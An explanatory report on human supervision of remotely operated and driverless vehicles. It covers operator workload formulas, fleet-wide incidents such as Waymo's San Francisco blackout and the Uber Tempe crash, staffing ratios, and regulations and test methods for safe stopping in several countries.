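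Switching between vehicles adds to the delay because each time the operator opens a new camera view, they have to work out where the vehicle is, which way it is facing and why it stopped. If this takes 10 seconds, the interaction time rises to 30 seconds and the formula gives 7 vehicles instead of 10. An operator who still supervised 10 would keep each stopped vehicle waiting for over 100 seconds on average.

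If all ten vehicles request help at the same moment, the last one waits three minutes even if switching between vehicles takes no time. That is tolerable for a tractor stopped behind a pallet but not for one stopped on a level crossing, so the control room needs a way to put urgent requests first.

When ten people jointly look after 100 vehicles, the vehicles wait less for help than if each person looked after ten, because somebody in the team is usually free. But each person knows less about any particular vehicle's surroundings, so they take longer to switch to it. Sharing helps only if the vehicles run into trouble independently of one another.

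### Hands off the controls, eyes on the screen

An experiment at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory revealed a different weakness in the formula. In *Reduction of User Interaction by Autonomy*, Morfopoulos, McHenry and Matthies measured how much work a small tracked robot saved its operator in an urban setting. The robot had a pair of cameras and a laser scanner. In its more autonomous mode, the operator picked a direction and distance of up to 30 metres on the camera image, and the robot drove there, steering around obstacles it detected. It could also climb a flight of stairs by itself.

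One experienced operator drove two courses that he had already walked. The easy one was about 270 metres of paved road. The hard one was shorter, with grass, a kerb, parked and moving cars, a narrow path and two flights of stairs. He did each course twice by remote driving and twice with the autonomous functions, while software logged every mouse click and drag.

| | Easy course, remote driving | Easy course, autonomous functions | Hard course, remote driving | Hard course, autonomous functions |
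|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent interacting | 99%, 92% | 30%, 26% | 81%, 79% | 51%, 45% |
| Average stretch without interaction | – | 15 s, 19 s | – | 10 s, 13 s |
| Time to finish | 264 s, 380 s | 355 s, 370 s | 423 s, 459 s | 448 s, 488 s |

The autonomous functions cut the share of time the operator spent interacting with the robot by about 70 per cent on the easy course and 40 per cent on the hard one. They did not make the runs faster, because the operator could choose only destinations already in view of the robot's camera and had to set up each leg separately.

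If the operator interacts with the robot for a share p of the time, the formula reduces to 1/p, which gives about 3.6 robots per person on the easy course and 2.1 on the hard one. But the operator could not have managed even two, because he watched the screen throughout every run. Morfopoulos and colleagues call this "a critical flaw" for any real application.

The operator had to keep watching because the robot could not detect holes or drops and did not distinguish moving cars from stationary ones. On the hard course, it would have driven into a sunken planter if he had not cancelled that leg of the route and chosen another. Goodrich and Crandall had measured the effects of neglecting a robot mostly in simulation, by giving people a second task. The laboratory team did not try this with a real robot because traffic or an undetected drop might have destroyed it.

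The percentages are rough because the experiment had only one operator and two runs in each condition. But it shows why the interaction time in the formula has to include time spent watching, even when the operator touches nothing. If the operator cannot safely look away, neglect time is zero, however long the robot drives by itself. Neglect time depends on the worst hazard the vehicle may meet and cannot handle, so a robot that handles nine hazards out of ten helps the operator little if the tenth could come at any moment. Adding detection of drops and moving objects might have freed more of the operator's attention than any improvement in route planning.

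### When many vehicles need help at once

Queueing calculations usually assume that requests for help are independent, but a single event can leave a whole fleet needing help at once. If the floodlights fail in the freight yard, all 20 tractors may stop within a minute. If they are helped one at a time and each takes 20 seconds, the last would wait more than six minutes, even if every tractor normally runs for hours without help.

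On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came in a "concentrated spike", which created a backlog that delayed the answers and added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

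City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a page by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand. Stalled cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters going to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests had slowed its responses to its cars and to emergency crews calling its hotline.

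Waymo probably had enough assistants for the total amount of work. Two months later, it had about 70 on duty. If it had the same number in December, and each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, the whole day's requests would have taken them 50 minutes. But the requests came close together, and Waymo gives each one only to an assistant with the right certification, so not all 70 could have answered. Some cars also needed more than an answer because, as Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet and society, points out, robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Staff might have had to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult when each assistant deals with one car at a time.

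Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who reconstructed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. But Waymo had designed the cars to request confirmation, a check it says it introduced out of caution in its early days. The check causes little trouble when a few cars meet one broken signal, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. It became a bottleneck when hundreds of cars met dark signals on the same evening. Waymo is addressing this partly onboard, by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross such junctions "more decisively".

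That remedy gives the whole fleet one answer instead of many separate ones. It removes the queue, but a mistake in that answer would affect every car. An instruction to treat dark signals as four-way stops is also wrong at a junction where a police officer is directing traffic, as officers were that evening. The cars still had trouble with such junctions nearly a year later. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled the cars in November 2026 over problems with manually controlled junctions and closed motorway lanes.

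In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman warns that counting requests for remote help works against safety if it pressures engineers to keep the count low, because a car that should have asked for help may do something dangerous instead. He also wants companies to be able to bring in more remote staff quickly during a power cut or an earthquake.

Other fleets have stopped together since then. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, halted in traffic in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. Police reported no injuries, and their preliminary finding was a system failure. One passenger saw a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, and an agent blamed a network fault, according to FintecDaily's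 *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Service resumed in parts of the outer districts in August, although Baidu had not published the cause.

*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news article, attributes the Wuhan stoppage to a lost connection with the company's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal risk manoeuvre that stopped the cars where they were. If that is right, more remote staff would not have helped, because they could not have connected to the cars. Stopping in place is a reasonable fallback for one car, but about a hundred cars did it at once and blocked main roads. The article also reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger stranded on an elevated road for almost two hours.

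*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes Waymo cars that idled in gridlocked holiday traffic in July 2026 until their batteries were flat, then blocked the road for hours. Once a car's battery is flat, a remote assistant can only send a tow truck. The cars could have prevented this by leaving for a depot or a parking space while they still had enough charge.

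A fleet operator can also limit the number of vehicles on the road. Zoox told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available, call in more people or transfer work to another centre if necessary. These measures prevent a slow build-up of work, but they are less useful when the power fails across a third of a city while the cars are already out.

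### A supervisor with nothing to do

Too little work causes a different problem. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car, and a safety driver sat at the wheel to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

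| Time before impact | Speed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph (71 km/h) | Radar detected the woman; the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle" and "other"; predicted no conflict |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | Classified her as a bicycle; still predicted no conflict |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Classified her as "other", partly in its lane; planned to steer round her |
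| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Classified her as a bicycle fully in its path; could no longer steer round her; held back braking for a second |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Began to slow gradually and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph (63 km/h) | Disengaged when the safety driver turned the wheel |

The system detected the woman early enough but failed to predict that she would cross its path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore treated her as a new object, usually standing still or travelling along the next lane, when she was walking steadily across the road.

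Uber had restricted or switched off braking functions that might have helped. It had added a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but she got no alert when it began. After the pause, the system would brake at its maximum only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it slowed the car gently. Uber's design also turned off the forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking fitted by the car's maker, Volvo, whenever Uber's own system was driving.

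The safety driver was supposed to make up for all this. Uber required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, take over in an emergency, and report unusual events on a tablet. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television programme. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and first braked 0.7 seconds after it.

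The NTSB gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. So the crash does not show that supervision can never work. By the stopping formula, a driver at 44 mph who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 58 metres to stop, so she would have had to recognise the danger about three seconds before the impact. An onboard system that responded in 0.3 seconds could have waited until about 1.7 seconds before the impact. The car's actual system had detected the woman almost four seconds earlier than that.

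The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for any driver to react. The driver could have helped only by noticing the danger without the system's help, but the system had been driving for 19 minutes and had taken over all the work that normally keeps a driver's attention on the road. The NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works.

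The system registered the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Even then, braking at 7 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay would have reduced the speed at which the car hit the woman from 39 mph to about 27, and roughly halved the energy. Nobody can tell whether she would have survived. But the system paused for one second, leaving the response to a supervisor who was less able to act in that time than the car was.

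The NTSB also faulted Uber, which had reduced its crew from two people to one and seldom reviewed the recordings from its driver cameras. Afterwards Uber put a second person back in each car and began to monitor their attention in real time. It also left Volvo's braking and warning systems on, and changed its own system to keep its tracking history and to brake fully even when it could not prevent a collision.

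A second person in each car makes sense during testing but defeats the purpose of a driverless fleet. Someone supervising ten cars remotely would also have had to be watching the right one during those few seconds, through a delayed video feed. According to the Axios newsletter on mobility, watching many drones at once can overwhelm military drone operators, and they get bored and less alert when things are quiet.

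Most robotaxi companies now avoid asking people to watch their cars. Waymo says its assistants only answer requests from the cars and do not monitor them for problems. This spares the assistants a task that people do badly, but nobody helps if a car doesn't recognise that it is in trouble. Uber's system would have been no safer with this arrangement, because it predicted no serious conflict until 1.2 seconds before the impact, so nothing would have triggered a request earlier.

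Answering requests all day is tiring too, and companies manage this fatigue differently. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and keeps shifts under eight hours. Shifts at the trucking company Aurora last 12 hours. Tesla uses software to detect inattention. None of these companies has published evidence on how these arrangements affect mistakes.

### Staff per vehicle in practice

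Waymo has disclosed the most. Its figures for 17 February 2026 work out to about 43 cars for each assistant on duty (Waymo, 2026). About half of the assistants work in the Philippines, and a team in the United States handles collisions and other complex cases.

The ratio is some evidence, but not proof, that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking for help. Human Progress, a website that collects evidence of improving living standards, treats it as proof. Waymo's cars provide about 400,000 rides and drive four million miles a week, so each hour of an assistant's time covers about 34 rides and 340 miles. An assistant who worked without a pause could give 180 answers of 20 seconds each in that hour, enough for about five requests per ride, or one about every two miles. The real rate may be far lower, but Waymo keeps it confidential. The company says that the rate per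 mile is falling, and that the cars usually resolve their own questions before an assistant replies.

With 43 cars per person and 20-second interactions, the formula similarly implies a neglect time of 14 minutes. Idle time among the assistants would make the true figure longer, while cars parked at depots would make it shorter. One person cannot steer 43 cars at once, so the ratio rules out continuous remote driving.

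| Fleet | Vehicles per remote worker | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vay, during remote driving | 1 | One driver handles one car at a time |
| Chinese robotaxis, under earlier rules | About 3 | Human Progress; regulators have since relaxed the requirement |
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43 | Whole fleet divided by assistants on duty worldwide |

These numbers can't be used to compare the cars' onboard competence. The Chinese figure was a legal requirement, which Human Progress attributes partly to worries about taxi drivers' jobs, so the cars might have managed with fewer people. Waymo's figure leaves out the mechanics, tow crews and local staff who deal with cars on the street. It is also a worldwide average, so it is a poor guide to how many people were available to San Francisco on the night of the power cut. At the hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to tell supervisors the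 ratio of remote staff to operating vehicles, or when the company would have more capacity. None of the other six companies that replied to Markey gave a ratio.

Better onboard competence changed the kind of help Motional's cars needed from remote staff. In 2022, about 90 per cent of the company's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share fell to about 6 per cent after the cars became better at changing lanes and avoiding things. Motional did not publish the number of interactions, so the total workload may have changed by more or less than this suggests. The remaining requests are presumably harder on average, because the cars now handle the easy ones, so each interaction would probably take longer.

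Falling request rates also give companies a reason to cut staff. Waymo told Markey that its staffing would change as the rate fell. If a company sets its staffing by the average number of requests, it will have fewer people to handle a surge each time better software lowers that average. If requests and staff both halve, each person's workload stays the same on an ordinary day, but each has twice as many cars to rescue when a power cut stops the whole fleet.

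### Whether remote assistance needs regulating

The companies say that their vehicles do not depend on remote assistants for safety. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that a truck's safety "should not be affected" if nobody answered its request, because it would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. Waymo, Zoox, Nuro, Motional and May Mobility gave similar assurances in the same set of letters, and all say that their vehicles can reject bad advice. Several treat details such as staffing ratios as trade secrets. Nuro says it supports regulation in proportion to the risk, and Waymo wants a single national framework for automated vehicles.

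Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026) outlines an essay by Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law. He uses the term "remote facilitators" for everyone who can affect a vehicle's movement from a distance, and considers their role safety-critical whether they steer the vehicle or only advise it. Harm can result from a lost or slow connection, a surge of requests, or a facilitator who is tired or misreads the scene. He wants regulators to look for unreasonable risks before anyone is hurt, but to let companies decide how to manage them.

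The companies' argument is strongest for a single vehicle with a competent fallback. If one truck gets no answer and pulls off the road, it probably does no harm. But if hundreds of cars wait for answers at once, they may together block an ambulance even though each has come to a stable stop. The school bus case is a problem for the companies' other assurance, because the car followed a wrong answer that it should have rejected.

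Wansley proposes three measures: adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing. In an adversarial audit, outsiders would presumably try to make the system fail, for example by giving a car a wrong answer or cutting its connection during a request. Waymo has already paid for a different kind of audit. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's centres, watched training and daily work, and confirmed that both followed the industry's own best practice. Such an audit can establish that staff follow the procedures, but not that the procedures will cope with a citywide power cut.

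Emergency simulations would address that gap. A regulator could ask a company to show what happens when 500 cars request help within five minutes, including how long the last one waits and how many block a lane while they wait. Vital City, a New York policy journal, also calls for stress tests in advance, with scenarios such as hurricanes, riots and cyberattacks. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, says the power cut showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. A simulation would also let a company keep its staffing ratio secret, because the regulator would test waiting times rather than staff numbers.

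With emergency geofencing, officials could mark an area that driverless vehicles must avoid or leave. This would keep more cars from driving into a blackout and joining the queue. Cars already inside would still need to get out or park, but if the mobile network had failed, the order would not reach them. They would have to recognise from the unlit traffic lights and the lost connection that they should stop somewhere they would not block an ambulance.

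## What rules require and how the baseline is tested

Germany now requires every remotely driven vehicle on a public road to have emergency braking and a way to stop by itself when the connection fails. The freight yard's tractor has neither, so a fleet operator would have to add both before using it on a German street. Other rules require different parts of the baseline, depending mainly on who is likely to be near the vehicle.

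*Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, 2025) is the German transport ministry's regulation on remote driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) covers the rules a UN forum adopted in June 2026 for automated driving systems. *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (China Daily, 2026) covers a mandatory Chinese standard. Warehouses and factories use ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks. In American coal mines, a 2015 rule from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) applies to cutting machines that a miner usually drives by remote control.

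| Machine and rule | Detecting and stopping | Going round | If the link or a safety system fails | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely driven road vehicle (Germany) | Emergency braking | Not required | Vehicle reaches a minimal risk state by itself | One driver per vehicle, driving throughout |
| Automated road vehicle (UN rules, Chinese standard) | Part of the whole driving task | Part of the whole driving task | Minimal risk manoeuvre | None while the system drives, or a person who takes over on request |
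| Driverless industrial truck (ISO 3691-4) | Detects people across the width of truck and load | Not required | Truck stops if personnel detection fails | Prepares the site; restarts trucks |
| Continuous mining machine (MSHA) | Stops before touching a miner who wears a tag | Not required | Machine cannot move normally if its detection equipment fails | Operator usually stands nearby with a remote control |
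| Small drone (EU and US rules) | Mostly the pilot's duty | Mostly the pilot's duty | Drone regains the link or ends the flight predictably (EU) | Pilot watches the drone and the sky |
| Ship (collision regulations, draft IMO code) | Constant lookout | Required | Ship enters a planned fallback state (draft code) | A master remains responsible |

Only automated road vehicles and ships must be able to steer round obstacles. An automated car has nobody else to steer it, and a large ship may need more than a kilometre to stop. The rules require the slower machines to be able to stop, but leave steering to the designer or operator. The German regulation exempts the armed forces, police and fire service where their official duties require it, so a military ground vehicle might use a German road without meeting the stopping or steering requirement.

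### Remote driving in Germany

The regulation took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. A remote driver may handle only one vehicle at a time, at no more than 80 km/h, in an area that the responsible state authority has approved.

If the connection breaks or a system needed for driving fails, the vehicle must detect this by itself and reach a minimal risk state without endangering other road users. In that state, the vehicle is stopped in the safest place possible with its hazard lights on. But the regulation does not specify how well the vehicle must sense its surroundings or steer on the way there. It expressly allows the manoeuvre to use functions less capable than those of a highly automated car. The Federal Motor Transport Authority, which licenses the vehicles, therefore has to judge whether braking in the lane is good enough. The braking simulations described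 earlier suggest that braking in the lane would often not be good enough on a busy street.

The emergency braking requirement is more precise. The braking system must be functionally separate from the one that handles a lost connection, so a maker cannot count one function toward both requirements. It must also meet the UN approval rules for emergency braking or an equivalent standard. For cars and vans, that means UN Regulation 152, which requires braking for pedestrians at speeds from at least 20 to 60 km/h. A remotely driven van moving along a row of parked cars at 15 km/h is below that range, so its approval does not show that it would brake for a person there. Near the top of the range, a system can pass even if the car hits the test dummy at a reduced speed.

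The regulation also limits latency. The video delay and the command delay together should not exceed 0.2 seconds. If they do, the station calculates a lower speed at which the vehicle covers no more ground during the delay than it would have covered in 0.2 seconds at its old speed. With a total delay of L seconds and a speed of v, the new limit is

v × 0.2/L

At 50 km/h with a delay of 0.25 seconds, the remote driver must slow to 40 km/h. If the delay is still 0.25 seconds at 40 km/h, the station repeats the calculation from that speed, which gives 32 km/h and then about 26 km/h. If the link stays slightly too slow, the driver therefore has to keep braking in steps towards walking pace. The vehicle has to act by itself only when the link breaks.

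Some requirements address the weaknesses of the remote view. For cars and vans, the station must provide a forward view of at least 210 degrees, five times that of the fixed camera in the Sandia experiments. It must also display the stopping distance, including the distance covered during the delay, and check that the driver is present and attentive. If the driver leaves the seat, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk state. Remote driving may resume only after someone has identified and fixed the cause of the stop.

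*Germany*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, questions the regulation's legal basis. The ministry issued it under a clause that allows experiments only if they do not endanger road safety, and the conference of German transport ministers had considered that clause unsuitable. The firm also points out that German law expects drivers to put out a warning triangle and wait at the scene of an accident, which a driver in a control centre cannot do.

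Each vehicle's owner must pay for an independent scientific evaluation, with yearly interim reports and a final report 36 months after registration. No final report is therefore due before December 2028.

### Britain's undecided rules

Britain has no equivalent regulation. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, advised the government in *Remote Driving* (2023) on whether to allow remote driving beyond the driver's line of sight. The commission had asked companies, insurers and safety groups how capable a vehicle's response to a lost connection should be, and they disagreed.

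Trilvee, a company planning to deliver hire cars by remote driving, favoured a "controlled stop in path", in which the car brakes firmly and holds its course. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents wanted the car to at least drive to the next convenient stopping place and pull over. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, thought an adequate response would in effect need an automated driving system, and the law should regulate it as one. TRL, a transport research company, would require such a system on motorways but thought an emergency stop might be enough at low speed in towns.

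The Law Commission concluded that every vehicle driven from beyond the line of sight needs some system for reducing the risk when the connection fails, and that how sophisticated the system must be depends on where the vehicle operates. A car that brakes in a straight line where its lane curves to the left could cross into oncoming traffic, so the commission considered this response acceptable only in limited settings, such as straight roads at very low speeds. Following the lane while braking would avoid oncoming traffic but leave the car at risk of being struck from behind.

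The commission therefore recommended that the organisation running the vehicles submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular operation is safe. It would cover ten subjects, including the network, the response to a lost connection, staff attention and rest, and procedures after an incident. In the short term, the commission suggested banning remote driving from beyond the line of sight without a safety driver in the vehicle, unless the organisation obtains a special order.

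The government has not settled the question. According to the project page for the Law Commission's *Remote driving*, the government has yet to decide on the paper's conclusions. In December 2025 the Department for Transport asked, in its call for evidence *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, when licensed operators of automated vehicles should be allowed to use remote driving, for example to move a broken-down vehicle to the roadside or drive a lorry between a motorway and a depot. The call closed on 5 March 2026 and the responses are under review, according to the Welsh Government (2025). Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* notes that much of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 still depends on secondary legislation.

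These plans cover remote driving that supports an automated vehicle. A company that only delivers ordinary cars by remote driving would need the separate licence that the Law Commission proposed. The call for evidence states that remote assistance should not be safety-critical, and that the automated driving system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Under that principle, an assistant's wrong answer should not have been enough to make the Waymo car in Austin pass the school bus.

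### Automated vehicles under UN, Chinese and American rules

The UN rules apply to vehicles whose automated driving system performs the whole driving task, so they don't cover a car that relies entirely on a remote driver. According to UN News, a manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system, record safety data, and monitor the vehicles after they go on sale. The proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires the evidence to include simulation, track tests and driving on real roads.

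China's standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It uses a similar benchmark, the safety of a qualified and attentive human driver. A Level 3 system drives under specific conditions but may ask a person in the vehicle to take over. If that person does not respond, the vehicle must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also mentions a mandatory way to override the system by deactivating it.

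Comparing a driverless vehicle with a human driver helps investigators judge how well it detects pedestrians, since they can ask whether an attentive person would have noticed a child and braked. The comparison is less useful for judging how the vehicle responds to a lost connection, because a driver in the cab never loses the link to the brakes and there is no ordinary human performance to compare with that response.

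The United States supported the UN rules, but they will not bind American manufacturers unless NHTSA adopts them through its own process. The country has even fewer rules for remote operation. The Ohio Department of Transportation's *Regulatory Assessment for Remote Assistance and Remote Driving* (2026) describes a research project, due to finish in February 2027, that starts from the premise that there are no minimum standards for latency, network availability, response times, staffing and training. Many state laws on automated driving do not mention remote staff, and those that do require only a valid licence. No state requires a vehicle to tell passengers when a remote driver is controlling it, whereas Germany requires a signal when remote control begins and a display for as long as it lasts.

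American rules on emergency braking are much more specific. A standard that NHTSA issued in 2024 requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for pedestrians, in darkness as well as daylight, at speeds from 10 to 73 km/h. That range would include the van passing parked cars at 15 km/h. The original deadline was September 2029, but NHTSA extended it by two years in November 2026, in the same announcement that reported the weaknesses in low light. The standard applies to vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), so a heavier lorry or yard tractor would not have to meet it.

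### Coal miners crushed by machines they controlled

MSHA introduced its rule after continuous mining machines had killed miners standing beside them. These machines are low, heavy tracked vehicles with a rotating drum that cuts coal from the face. Operators used to ride on them. Remote control let operators stay back from the dust and from newly exposed roof that might fall, but many stood close to the machine in the narrow tunnel to watch what it was doing.

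When a continuous mining machine moves to a new position, it steers by driving its two tracks at different speeds, so its ends swing sideways. If a machine 10 metres long turns 10 degrees about its centre, each end moves almost 90 centimetres to the side, which may be all the space between the machine and the wall. An operator who presses the wrong control, or who is concentrating on the cutting drum while the rear swings round, has very little time to get clear. Between 1984 and 2014, these machines killed about 35 miners by crushing, pinning or striking them.

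These operators had almost no delay and could look directly at the machine, so better video or a faster network would not have saved them. A person can misjudge a movement or stand in the wrong place even at close range, so the machine needs its own way to stop.

The rule requires a machine that is travelling or repositioning to stop before it touches a miner. Usually, generators on the machine create a magnetic field, and a device on the miner's belt measures the field's strength to estimate the distance between them. The system warns the miner before it stops the machine. If a detection component on the machine fails, the machine may move only to leave an unsafe place for repair. MSHA phased in the requirement, and the final deadline, for older machines that had no such system, was March 2018.

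Magnetic detection works in dust and darkness, and it can find a miner behind a corner. But the system detects only the device the miner wears, so it can't protect someone who has left theirs in the changing room. Other electronics on the miner's belt may also interfere with it. In a mine, a supervisor can check that every worker is wearing a device before the shift. The lorry driver looking for the office in the freight yard would have to collect one at the gate and wear it correctly. The tractor would therefore still need sensors that can detect people without a device.

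### Industrial trucks, drones and ships

ISO 3691-4 requires a driverless truck to detect people, whatever they are wearing, across the full width of the truck and its load in the direction of travel, and to stop before any rigid part hits them. The standard also requires the site manager to prepare the route. Where there is less than about half a metre of space at the side, a truck could trap someone against a wall, so the site needs extra measures such as lower speeds and warnings. A truck may work without personnel detection in a closed zone that people cannot enter while the truck is moving, the same principle as the barriers round the underground loaders.

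The standard excludes remotely controlled trucks, so its requirements for detecting people apply to an automated tug in a warehouse but not to the freight tractor, which a person steers from a control room. This gap makes little sense from a loader's point of view, since either machine can hit them. The standard also excludes the extra hazards of public roads and areas open to the public, where people have had no briefing.

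American rules require the pilot of a small drone to give way to other aircraft and normally to keep the drone in sight. When the drone flies out of sight, equipment or other people have to watch for aircraft instead. Onboard cameras, ground radar and receivers that pick up aircraft position signals can help, although a receiver can't detect an aircraft that sends no signal. For several classes of drone, EU rules require a reliable and predictable way to regain a lost control link or end the flight with as little danger to others as possible. A drone that returns home automatically still needs a clear path, because it could hit a crane if it flew straight back.

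At sea, the international collision regulations of 1972 require every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight, hearing and all other suitable means, and set out which vessel gives way. Those duties were not written for crewless ships, so the International Maritime Organization has been preparing a separate code. It planned a voluntary code for May 2026 and a mandatory one in force from January 2032. Drafts kept a human master responsible for every ship, though not necessarily on board. They also called for a planned fallback state for when the ship cannot continue normally, such as anchoring or holding its position, depending on the ship.

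### Testing the tractor

Suppose the freight yard's owner has fitted the tractor with sensors, automatic brakes and a timer that detects a lost connection. Engineers have to find out whether these work in this yard. They start by recording the tractor's speed in each area, the slopes and surfaces, the lighting, the heaviest trailer and the places where people walk.

Three speeds, two trailer weights, wet and dry ground, and day and night make 24 conditions. Five test objects bring the total to 120 combinations, or 1,200 runs if each is tested ten times. The engineers can save time by concentrating on difficult cases, such as a heavy trailer on wet ground at night. They still need some slow runs, because a person lying close to the tractor may be below a high sensor's field of view.

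ISO 3691-4 provides two cylinders for testing personnel detection. One is 20 centimetres across and 60 long, and lies across the truck's path to roughly represent a body on the ground. The other is 7 centimetres across and stands 40 centimetres high, like a lower leg. Testers can reproduce these cylinders anywhere, but they don't represent a moving person or someone in dark overalls. The yard therefore also needs adult and child dummies, including one that a motorised platform can pull out from behind a trailer.

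The tests should also include harmless objects, because a tractor could pass every pedestrian test by stopping for everything. NHTSA's emergency braking standard includes a steel plate on the road and a gap between two parked cars, neither of which should cause hard braking. In the yard, the engineers might use steam, puddles and loose plastic.

In each run, the engineers record when the dummy comes into view, when the software detects it, when the brakes take effect and how much space remains after the stop. They learn much more from the remaining space than from a pass or a fail. If it averages one metre over 20 runs, with a standard deviation of half a metre, and follows a normal distribution, about one run in 44 would end in contact. Yet there is a 63 per cent chance that all 20 runs end without contact, so counting passes and fails would probably miss the problem.

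In the next tests, the engineers cut the link at full speed. By the earlier calculation, the tractor should stop about 4.1 metres after the last command arrives. If it takes five metres, the timer or the brakes are slower than the designers assumed. The engineers repeat the test on bends and slopes, and with a dummy stepping out just as the link fails. They also freeze the video while letting commands through, and slow the link down gradually. When they restore the link, the tractor should discard all the old commands and stay where it is.

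Testers then cause faults in the vehicle. They can put a bag over the laser scanner, smear mud on a camera, reduce the brake pressure or stop one of the computer's programs. A disconnected scanner is easy to detect because its data stop arriving. A scanner that keeps sending its last good scan is more dangerous, because the software could keep receiving a scan of an empty lane after someone has stepped into it. The test should therefore include frozen sensor data as well as missing data.

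Finally, the remote operators use the tractors for normal work, at first with a safety driver aboard or with visitors kept out. German authorities can also require a safety driver for an initial period, or forbid passengers and goods. The engineers should stage some problems without warning, because operators respond faster when they expect a failure. They should also stop several tractors at once, and count how often operators override the protection and how often those overrides are wrong. If the operators dismiss a hidden dummy as a false alarm, the site needs better cameras or stricter override rules, even if the tractor braked correctly.

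A software update can invalidate any of these results. In Germany, the owner must report changes to the approved system and may not use the vehicle on public roads again until the authority agrees. The yard can follow the same principle by repeating the affected tests after each update.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose the tractor stops for the dummy in all 300 runs. If the true chance of failure in each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is

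(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper 95 per cent limit is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5 per cent likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 300 clean runs, the limit is 1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, but these runs alone support only the statement that it is below 1 per cent.

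| Runs without a failure | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A 1 per cent failure rate gives poor protection in a busy yard. If 20 tractors each have to stop for a person ten times a day, a rate just under 1 per cent would mean almost two failures a day. To support a claim of less than one failure in a year of 250 working days, the engineers would need about 150,000 test runs without a failure. At two minutes a run, this would take nearly seven months of testing day and night.

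One failure in 300 runs raises the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent, and getting it back below 1 per cent takes roughly 474 runs in total with no more than one failure. If engineers correct the software, they cannot delete the failed run and keep the other 299, because those runs tested the old version.

The calculation also assumes that the runs represent conditions in the yard. Three hundred runs with the same dummy in the same place may show that the tractor can stop for that dummy, but they are little evidence that it would stop for a mechanic crouching in the rain. A detector that always misses dark clothing against a dark wall could pass every run if none of them included that combination.

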